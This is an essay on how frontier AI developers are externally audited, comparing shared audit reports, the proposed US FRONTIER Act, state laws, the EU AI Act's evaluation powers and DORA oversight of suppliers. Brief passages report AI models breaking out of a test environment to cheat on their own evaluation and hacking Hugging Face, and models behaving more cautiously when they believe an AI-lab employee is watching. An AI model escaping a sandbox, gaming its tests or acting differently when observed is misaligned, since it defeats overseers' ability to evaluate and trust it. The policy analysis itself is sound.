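Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. It cites the Hugging Face hack, where the problem arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to have caught it. No developer will give that kind of access to the auditors of a thousand customers. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets a few evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

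The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of organisations that have deep access. If each has a 1 percent chance of a serious leak in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 3 percent with three organisations and 63 percent with a hundred. The real probabilities are unknown, but attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March thieves stole one of its access keys for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. The audit department of a medium-sized insurer could make the same mistake as this specialist evaluator.

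Most customers have no use for a model's weights. Pinsent Masons' *Financial services firms need to secure oversight of suppliers’ AI use* advises financial firms to ask for records of how a supplier manages and validates its models, summaries of the validation, and the results of monitoring. The firms could also ask for a right to inspect how the supplier supervises, tests and updates its AI tools. They can do all of this without seeing the algorithms, which suppliers are generally unwilling to disclose.

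The lawyers' advice is weaker support for sharing a report than it first appears, because it concerns suppliers that use AI as one of their tools, such as a payroll company that sorts queries with a chatbot. The lawyers say that customers of these suppliers need not assess the models as if they were buying an AI system, but the bank with the loan applications is buying one. The lawyers also assume that the customer has separately secured formal audit rights.

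Relying on a few shared examiners also creates a security risk, because an organisation that works inside several developers knows secrets from all of them. Brundage and colleagues note this risk and recommend using supervised devices, working on the developer's premises and dividing sensitive material among different auditors. These precautions are easier to impose on three organisations than on hundreds. The security argument is therefore sound for weights, unreleased models and details of safeguards but, as with cloud audits, it does not justify refusing interviews or access records.

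### Comparing one developer with another

A customer choosing between developers wants results it can compare. Brundage and colleagues think that credible audits would improve the market. Without them, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on safety, and buyers cannot tell the two apart. Auditors who see several companies can also notice faults the companies share and pass on remedies.

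Comparing models requires common criteria and methods, which a shared report does not guarantee. If five examiners use different methods, readers can't use their reports to rank the models. The bank can run its five hundred applications through three models and get a precise comparison on the task it cares about. It needs outside examiners to compare what it cannot test, such as how well each developer guards its weights or whether a model behaves differently inside the developer's company.

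Those are also the areas where common criteria are least developed. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, doubts that there is yet much for an auditor to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test. The tester's identity can also affect the results. Krywko describes an experiment by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce in which frontier models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the user for an employee of an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but an examiner using a staff account might see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

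Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state safety claims and evaluators publicly confirm or refute them. If several developers made the same claims, readers could compare the verdicts. Brundage and colleagues also propose measuring how often different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would show readers how far to trust such comparisons. Until this work is further along, comparability is the weakest of the five arguments.

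### Customers who could never examine a developer

Without a shared report, small customers would usually have no outside assurance about a model. Suppose such assurance is worth $50,000 to a credit union. It will never commission a million-dollar examination, but it might well pay someone $20,000 to study a report, and accept the gaps that remain. Brundage and colleagues expect shared audits to help most where a buyer has little AI expertise. They also see a legal benefit, because courts have not yet settled how careful a buyer of frontier AI must be, and a buyer that relied on a recognised audit could more easily show that it had taken reasonable care.

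A published report would also reach customers in countries with few evaluators of their own. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that evaluation is concentrated in well-resourced places and that people from the Global South are underrepresented among evaluators. However, a shared report's examiners may not have thought to test the languages and uses that matter to these customers.

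Under the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose, the developer's board and some regulators would see the full report, while small customers and other outsiders would see only a summary. A credit union might treat that summary as a seal of approval, as happened with SAS 70 reports.

Much of the risk may also lie outside the examined model, in the tools and instructions around it. Fathom compares testing the model alone to "crash-testing the engine, not the car". The credit union's software supplier has probably built much of what surrounds the model. Brundage and colleagues accept that particular uses need their own assessments, but reply that nobody can fully trust an assessment of the finished product unless someone has audited the model inside it.

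An intermediary could do some of the reading for small customers. An insurer that covers five hundred credit unions could study the full report once, if the developer allowed it, and offer better terms to those that use an audited model. Small customers can also benefit from examinations by large ones. If a big bank finds that a developer's former staff still have access to customer files, the developer will presumably cut off their access to every customer's files.

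### Adding to a right or replacing it

Few people dispute that a competent shared report is better than no examination. The main exception is when readers trust the report too much and drop precautions they would otherwise have taken. Supporters of sharing mostly do not make the much larger claim that the report can replace a customer's or regulator's right to examine the developer. Brundage and colleagues write that auditing complements regulation and does not replace it. Pinsent Masons tells its readers to secure audit rights anyway, and under the FINOS scheme each bank still assesses its own controls.

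Fathom comes closer to replacing direct access with shared reports in one respect. Axios' *Bill spotlight* describes Fathom's proposal to give developers who volunteer for certification some protection from legal claims. This would not change a customer's audit rights, but it could weaken the customer's other remedies if the examiner missed something. Otherwise, shared reports are more likely to replace direct access through contracts, when a developer offers its report without a right of access and the customer is too small to object.

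To justify replacing direct access with a shared report, supporters would have to show that customers do harm by holding a right to examine models, even if they seldom use it. The cost argument does not show this, because only the examinations that customers carry out cost money. If one customer in a hundred used its right against all five developers each year, the fifty extra examinations in the example would cost $50 million, compared with the $1.1 billion that customers already spend on reading and supplementing the reports. The shortage of experts is a more serious problem, since those fifty examinations would take about 60 person-years of expert work, ten times as much as the shared ones. The ten customers could avoid most of that work by pooling their audits, as European banks do with cloud providers. Security is the best reason to refuse access, because a developer cannot take back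 stolen weights, but it justifies withholding only particular kinds of access.

Replacement would also change the meaning of *g* in the calculation. A customer with a right to examine can pay to fill a gap in the report. Without that right, the bank can still test how the model reads its loan applications, but it cannot pay to find out who at the developer has opened them, so it has to accept that risk or give up the model.

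## US laws and bills that rely on outside examiners

Most US proposals for examining frontier developers rely on shared audit reports. The most demanding would require a developer to hire an outside examiner and publish a version of the results, but would not give the developer's customers a right to examine anything themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, so a law that requires an examination can't guarantee that the report will be informative.

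The most detailed design is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a wider proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

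That forerunner was a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), every large frontier developer would have had to hire a licensed IVO to check twice a year whether it complied and whether its precautions were adequate. The duty would have expired after three years, whereas the July bill has no expiry date. The July bill also has ordinary auditors check compliance and IVOs assess only the largest developers.

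CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill, and Fathom welcomed the bill as the start of a competitive market in verification. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed it waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session of Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

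### Which developers and which risks

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by size. A company moves into a higher class only if it and its affiliates together pass both financial thresholds.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing power used to train a model** | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| **Revenue over the past 36 months** | No minimum | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
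| **Spending on AI development over the past 36 months** | No minimum | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| **Outside examination** | None | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit, and an IVO assessment at least every six months |

Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could make the law cover that company again.

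The examinations concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition does not cover a model that misreads ten thousand loan applications or a developer that lets too many engineers open the loan files. Even an excellent report could therefore leave the bank from the earlier examples without an answer to either of its main questions.

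### The yearly compliance audit

Each large developer would have to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. It would also have to hire a third party every year to check whether it had followed the framework. The first audit would be due a year after the bill became law or 90 days after the developer reached the threshold, whichever was later.

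Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before each new model is released, outside testers will check whether it could help someone make biological weapons. An auditor comparing the test reports with the release dates might find that one model went on sale three days before the testers had finished. The audit report would have to describe this deviation and the developer's reason for it. But the developer would have complied if the testers had finished on time, even if their test was far too easy. SAS 70 reports had the same weakness, because the examined company wrote the list of controls. The bill reduces the problem by directing the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the scheme, to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

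The FRONTIER Act does not require the auditor to have a licence, but the auditor must show competence and have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor timely access to the materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. It may require the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking notes or making copies. These restrictions protect secrets, but they would make it hard for anyone to recheck the auditor's work a year later.

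The bill also does not specify how sure the auditor must be before signing. It refers to "generally accepted auditing approaches" without choosing between reasonable and limited assurance. An auditor who tested a hundred decisions and one who mostly interviewed managers might both write that the developer had "substantially complied".

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late unless records are made as events happen. The bill's text supports this objection. Developers would have to keep the audit report for as long as they offer a frontier model and for five years afterward, but they would not have to record safety decisions when they make them. In the example, the auditor could discover the early release only if somebody had logged when the testers finished.

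### The licensed assessment

An IVO would have the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough. It would assess the framework, the company's management, how the company monitors risks and how it responds to those it detects. The assessment would also cover models the developer uses internally but has not released.

The FRONTIER Act calls precautions acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The simplest reading compares expected values. If a model brings benefits worth *B* a year and has a yearly probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, the precautions are adequate when *p* × *L* is less than *B*. A model with benefits of $200 billion a year and a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected loss is $100 billion a year.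 Many people would find a 2 percent chance of such a disaster unacceptable, whatever the benefits.

Nobody has a settled method for estimating any of these quantities, and the developer would probably supply much of the evidence about benefits. The Under Secretary could narrow the test by setting minimum requirements for assessments. Without them, two competent IVOs could examine the same model and disagree because one expected it to contribute more to medicine.

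To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. A developer could therefore choose its examiner from a list but could not choose the method, much like a cloud provider under the government's FedRAMP program. An IVO could subcontract specialist work but would remain responsible for the whole assessment, so an accounting firm might lead an assessment and hire evaluators to test the models.

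The IVO would get much the same access as a compliance auditor, on slightly better terms. The developer could impose only security rules that were reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, and the IVO would have to report any material limit on its work. The access clause mentions "systems" but not model weights, so an IVO that wanted white-box access would have to argue that it was reasonably necessary.

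An independent verification organisation (IVO) could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions. It could defend itself by showing that it had found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to record every doubt, which is useful, but a long list of minor warnings might make an important one easy to miss.

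If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first IVO with room for a client got its licence on 1 January 2028, the largest developers would have until 1 January 2029 to hire an IVO. The first assessment could then arrive as late as summer 2029, more than two years after the bill became law.

### What follows a critical assessment

An ordinary assessment under the FRONTIER Act would start a timetable of about a month:

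1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate changes before the government sees it.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another 7 days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the key findings with the IVO's opinion. By the same deadline, it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

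If an IVO later decided that a favourable finding no longer held, for example because the model had developed a new ability, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to check an earlier finding, see whether the developer had made promised corrections, or follow up on an incident. The bill seems to let officials assign this work to an IVO that the developer did not hire, which would be useful if officials distrusted the first IVO, but it leaves unclear who would pay.

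A developer that refused access or missed a deadline would risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. Under DORA, the EU's maximum daily penalty for a critical technology supplier is 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover. The American maximum is therefore higher for developers with yearly revenue below $36.5 billion and lower for those above it.

The bill requires a developer to describe the actions it has taken or intends to take, but contains no general duty to carry out the recommendations. A developer could apparently meet every deadline, reply that it intended to do nothing, forward the IVO's unfavourable opinion to the government and still comply. The Under Secretary's regulations could prevent this, because they must specify when corrective action becomes mandatory.

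The bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion of property after relying on a careless assessment could not sue the IVO. The drafters presumably feared that no small organisation would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt it. That concern is reasonable, but the protection leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for poor work. The compliance auditors, who have no licence, do not get this protection.

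### What the government could examine for itself

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents to federal officials within 72 hours. Every three months, large developers would normally also send officials a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could demand the unredacted IVO assessment and its supporting materials.

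The Attorney General and the Under Secretary would see less of the yearly compliance audits. One clause gives both officials a redacted report. Another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publication, so the Under Secretary would probably see the whole report and the Attorney General might not. Neither clause mentions the auditor's supporting materials.

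No section of the bill lets officials test a model themselves. The closest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Before making the formal finding, the Secretary would have to apply any relevant methods the department had published. Most methods for assessing a model require access to it, but the bill does not oblige the developer to give the Secretary any. Officials would have to work from the IVO's evidence, ask the developer to cooperate or, if the model was already on sale, use it as customers do.

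In an emergency, the Secretary could act before completing an assessment, through a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The government could therefore order a developer to switch off an unreleased model but could not order it to let government staff test that model first. The Secretary could perhaps make a government test one of the conditions for lifting an order, but that would not help with routine supervision. (Federal testing before release does exist, but it is voluntary.)

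A court could review the Secretary's final order only after it had taken effect. If a law instead required the government to convince a court before blocking a model, developers would be better protected from hasty or political orders. But officials who could not test the model would struggle to prove their case unless an outside evaluator had already found the danger.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk, including obligations to give assessors access to models, weights and training data. States could still set conditions for the AI systems they buy and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. A state could therefore demand access more easily as a customer than as a regulator. The bill would be less likely to preempt a rule like DORA, which covers technology suppliers of every kind, than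 one written for AI companies.

### What customers would receive

A customer would get the published versions of the compliance audit and the IVO assessment. The developer could remove trade secrets, details of its cybersecurity and its "risk-prevention mechanisms" from both, which could include much of what the examiner had reviewed. It would have to describe and justify each kind of removal. If an official complained that the redactions to an IVO assessment went too far, the Under Secretary would review them within 30 days. Customers would have no similar right to complain, and they could not obtain the full assessment from the government under freedom of information law.

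The FRONTIER Act requires the regular assessment to be published, but not the IVO's opinion on the developer's response. Customers could learn that an IVO had found a serious weakness but not whether it thought the planned fix would work.

Supplemental reports would also be withheld from the public. Suppose an IVO issues a favourable assessment on 1 January and withdraws its conclusion on 1 March. The government would know by 8 March, but the next regular assessment might not be due until 1 July, and the developer could take another 30 days to publish it. Customers might therefore rely on the withdrawn conclusion for almost five months.

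A bank could reduce this problem by asking for supplemental reports in its contract, since the bill does not forbid a developer to share them. It could also negotiate a right to conduct its own audit. But a large developer would have no legal duty to agree to either, and could cite its federally supervised assessment as a reason to refuse.

### How the states verify developers' promises

The first state laws on frontier AI require large developers to publish safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has done so since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from 2027. Neither law requires an outside audit, although MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that supporters had sought one in both states.

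The law firm Akerman argued, before Illinois acted, that neither California nor New York had a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their own frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes California's SB 53 more favourably, as trusting companies to design and disclose their practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims.

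The Carnegie report also says that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, which narrows the disagreement. Under SB 53, the state can punish a developer for breaking its promises, but only if it finds out. Incident reports reveal some failures, but they are unlikely to reveal that a company skipped a test if no incident followed.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires a yearly audit that the other two state laws lack. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond those laws. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), audits will begin on 1 January 2028 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Capitol News Illinois reports that, after objections from several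 parties including Anthropic, legislators postponed the start from 2027 and clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets.

The Illinois audit closely resembles the first layer of the FRONTIER Act, including the restrictions on note-taking, but has a broader scope. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version from May, requires the auditor to check compliance with a whole section of the law. That section mandates a framework that covers specified subjects and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The federal auditor would check only the framework. However, the May text gives the state's emergency management agency and attorney general only a redacted copy of the audit report, so Illinois officials might learn no more from it than the public does.

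The thresholds also differ. A company with little revenue that spends $2 billion on research over three years could fall under the federal bill but not the Illinois law. An established company that has trained a frontier model, earns $600 million in yearly revenue and spends modestly on AI could fall under only the Illinois law.

California then passed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 became Chapter 179, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The State Senate office of the bill's author describes it as a voluntary framework under which a state agency sets requirements for independent verification organizations (IVOs). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with standards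 for their independence, transparency and integrity.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) gives 1 January 2029 as the deadline for the register, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out a "covered AI audit". The term means an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer had followed its SB 53 framework would seem to qualify. From 2029, a developer would have to hire a registered auditor for such a check, but could still choose not to have one.

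The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would add a Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills. An expert from the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the framework was probably a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected, and that businesses looking for an assessor would know more about their options. For now, the framework mainly helps customers choose an auditor, but this does not oblige a developer to give that auditor access.

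According to DLA Piper, Virginia's law on IVOs, HB 797, imposes no requirements but directs officials to study whether an IVO system would be feasible. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups a Massachusetts Senate bill on frontier AI, S. 2630, with the California, New York and Illinois measures because they all centre on safety frameworks that developers must implement and publish.

| | FRONTIER Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 |
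|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Federal bill, not enacted | Law; audits start in 2028 | Law; register due by 2029 | Law; orders a study |
| **Duty to be examined** | Yearly audit, plus half-yearly assessments of the largest developers | Yearly audit of large developers | None | None |
| **Examiner's status** | Licence for IVOs only | No licence, but tests of competence and independence | State designation for IVOs; registration for auditors | No rules yet |
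| **Examiner's access** | Whatever is reasonably necessary, including staff and systems | Materials reasonably necessary | Depends on the developer's consent to an audit | None |
| **What the public gets** | Summaries and redacted reports | Summary and redacted report | Help in finding an auditor | No audit reports |
| **Regulator's own powers** | Can see IVO evidence, order more assessments and suspend a model | Can seek penalties of up to $3 million | Can set requirements for examiners | Can study the idea |

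The FRONTIER Act would probably override the Illinois audit requirement, which applies to developers. California's rules might survive, at least in part, because they apply to auditors. The Illinois law, SB 315, lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. Under the May text, that federal law must itself require independent audits.

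### What the designs take from cloud reports

The federal bill and the Illinois law keep the commercial structure of a SOC 2 report. The examined company hires the examiner, who compares its conduct with its own written commitments and produces one report for everyone. The public gets a reduced version, similar to a SOC 3 report. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers in Illinois consider firms with SOC 2 experience as auditors, though it expects that few candidates will have both formal audit experience and knowledge of AI safety.

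The IVO assessment goes well beyond this. A SOC 2 examiner gives an opinion on a past date or period, whereas an IVO would have to say within a week if its conclusion stopped being true. Regulators would receive its report at the same time as the developer, and could order another. The IVO would also judge whether the company's precautions were sufficient for the danger, but without shared criteria like those the AICPA provides for SOC 2 examiners. Each IVO would propose its own tests, so reports on two developers might not be comparable even if both came from licensed organisations.

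The American designs also leave out the conditions that European supervisors attached to shared cloud reports, such as the customer's right to request a wider scope or carry out its own audit. A published IVO assessment could not meet those conditions because it would cover only catastrophic risk and be partly redacted. The bank would still have to negotiate its own access with a developer that had already met its own government's requirements.

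## The case for customers' and regulators' own right to examine

Supporters of direct access think that anyone who must answer for a model's failures needs a way to examine it that does not depend on the developer's choices. Most do not object to shared reports, but they worry about readers who doubt a report and cannot check its findings themselves. Their reasons apply to both customers and regulators, but more strongly to regulators.

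The reason most familiar to banks for examining a model themselves is that they are responsible for the risks of using it. The law firm TLT notes in its commentary *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* that regulators can make a bank suspend or end its use of a critical supplier whose risks remain unaddressed. A bank could therefore lose its loan-reading system because of a fault it had no way to find.

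This argument shows that somebody independent of the developer must be able to examine the model, but that could be the regulator rather than a customer such as the bank. A restaurant answers for the food it serves, yet it can rely on public inspectors to visit the slaughterhouse because they have no stake in the sale. The regulator has no higher body to rely on, so it needs its own right to examine the model.

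The scope of an examination also limits what it can find. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 first broke out of a secure test environment, apparently to cheat on their own evaluation. Few customers would have thought to ask for a report on a developer's test computers, because customers never use them. After the incident, a regulator with its own right of access could add those computers to its examination the next day. Anyone who relies on a shared report has to wait for the next edition, and the developer may not agree to the change.

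A regulator must also be able to check the examiner. Reading the examiner's notes helps, but they don't show what tests nobody ran would have found. Suppose an evaluator reports 400 test results and 40 of them are wrong. A regulator that repeats 20 of the tests, chosen at random, has about an 88 percent chance of picking at least one with a wrong result. This check takes little work, but the regulator needs access to the model to do it. Under the FRONTIER Act, US officials could read an assessor's evidence but would have no right to repeat the tests.

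Finally, the prospect of an inspection may change how a developer behaves. If skipping a safety test saves $3 million and the fine is $600 million, a developer that cares only about money will run the test if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 0.5 percent. If inspectors would notice the omission on one visit in four, the chance of a visit only has to be above 2 percent.

The economist Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested whether audits deter theft on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4 percent to certainty cut the share of spending that went missing from about 28 to 19 percent, so the small chance of an audit had evidently left plenty of theft in place. Village officials and AI companies face different penalties, but the result is a reason to doubt that a right to examine deters misconduct when its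 holder almost never uses it.

### What the EU's AI Act lets the Commission examine

The EU has given the European Commission the broadest formal right to examine frontier models. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and stricter duties on developers of the most capable ones, which the act treats as a systemic risk. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

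*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers under the EU AI Act as a sequence. Under Article 91, the office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on the model. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with the act, reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

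According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model only after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and only for one of two reasons. It may check the developer's compliance if the documents are insufficient, or investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. The second reason is broad enough that the office could probably invoke it for most frontier models, but it does not obviously cover a model that misreads loan applications.

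Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface, which customers already have, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This left unclear how much access a developer had to give. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before the powers began, settled most of that question. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and a way to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, provided that the access suits the evaluation's purpose.

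Suppose a developer states in its documents that its model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks, but it ran those tests only in English. The AI Office might first ask the developer about its internal testing and safeguards, in what the act calls a structured dialogue. If the answers don't settle the matter, the Commission can issue a decision specifying the access it wants and a deadline. It could ask for the public model and a version without filters, then run the same requests in Polish and Greek.

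The regulation also addresses some ways a developer could comply and still frustrate the test. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity, which prevents a developer from offering a connection so slow that ten thousand tests would take a year. It can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do. A developer that read those logs would learn which questions the regulator asks and could train its next model to answer them well.

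The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts, and the developer does not choose them. The developer may object in writing that an expert does not meet the act's criteria. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (Article 101 of the act lists refusal among the grounds for this fine, though Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent.) In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the act.

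It isn't publicly known whether the Commission has used its power to evaluate a model since August. Article 92 does not require it to announce an evaluation or publish the findings, and a structured dialogue can take place in private. Christoph, writing before the powers began, treated the EU's Digital Services Act as the nearest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of that law beginning to apply to large platforms, but imposed no fines in the first year. The team behind those cases was larger and had years of experience in competition law.

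### Outside evaluators under the code of practice

Most of the leading developers have also accepted rules on outside evaluators by signing the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, in addition to testing it internally. The developer can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the developer must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards if one exists. It must publish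 its criteria for selecting them, and it may not retaliate against those who follow the agreed rules when testing the model and publishing their findings.

The ban on retaliation and the access to a less guarded version of the model are worth having, because an evaluator using an ordinary paid account has neither. However, the developer still picks the evaluators. An outsider who meets the published criteria can apply, but the code gives no bank or regulator its own right to examine the model.

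Signing the code also reduces direct scrutiny. Under its guidelines, the Commission will place more trust in signatories, while other developers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but the AI Office will tend to look less closely at companies that have chosen their own evaluators. That is a reason for it to evaluate a signatory's model occasionally without waiting for an alert.

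### Financial regulators and critical suppliers

On 18 November 2025, the EU's three financial authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector under DORA, which brought them under direct supervision. The list in FStech's *EU names 19 ‘critical’ tech providers under DORA* includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In choosing suppliers, the authorities consider how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt the financial system, how many important institutions depend on it, and whether another supplier could replace it.

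An overseer can inspect a designated supplier but has less power to make it fix faults. It issues recommendations, and the supplier must either follow them or explain why it will not. If the supplier's reasons are poor, the overseer can say so publicly, and the banks' supervisors can ultimately make banks stop using the service. But suppliers are designated because so many firms depend on them, and a threat to cut off a supplier is hard to believe when thousands of firms need it.

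Many of these suppliers have American parents. DORA bars financial firms from using a critical supplier based outside the EU unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation, so the overseer at least has a local company to deal with. Clancy and Pielichata reported doubts that this would be enough to control the cloud providers (*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, 2026). Steven Maijoor, the Dutch central bank's head of supervision, told Bloomberg that more use of AI also means more reliance on companies outside Europe (*AI Raises Big Tech’s Systemic Threat to EU Banks, Watchdog Warns*, 2025).

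Distance makes inspecting an AI developer much harder than examining its models. The developer's Dublin office might hold the sales contracts while the weights, the training staff and the unreleased models are in California. The overseer could not inspect the California office without the developer's consent. But an evaluator in Brussels can test a model over a secure connection, which the AI Act requires the developer to provide.

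Britain has a similar regime. The Treasury designates critical third parties, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them jointly. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Oversight covers only the services that matter to the financial system, and the government expects the list to stay short. British and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing such suppliers.

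Specialist AI developers may be the next companies the EU designates for oversight under DORA. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that these developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework, but that there was no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also describes this as something that could eventually happen. Both are trade press reports of conference remarks, so they are evidence of what officials expect rather than of a decision.

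Companies might volunteer for inspection because designation reassures banks and helps sell the product, or because it gives a developer an answer to customers who want to do their own inspections. TLT expects designated suppliers to resist customers' audit rights by arguing that regulators already monitor them. If that argument succeeded, banks and other financial firms could have less access to their suppliers but would remain just as responsible for them.

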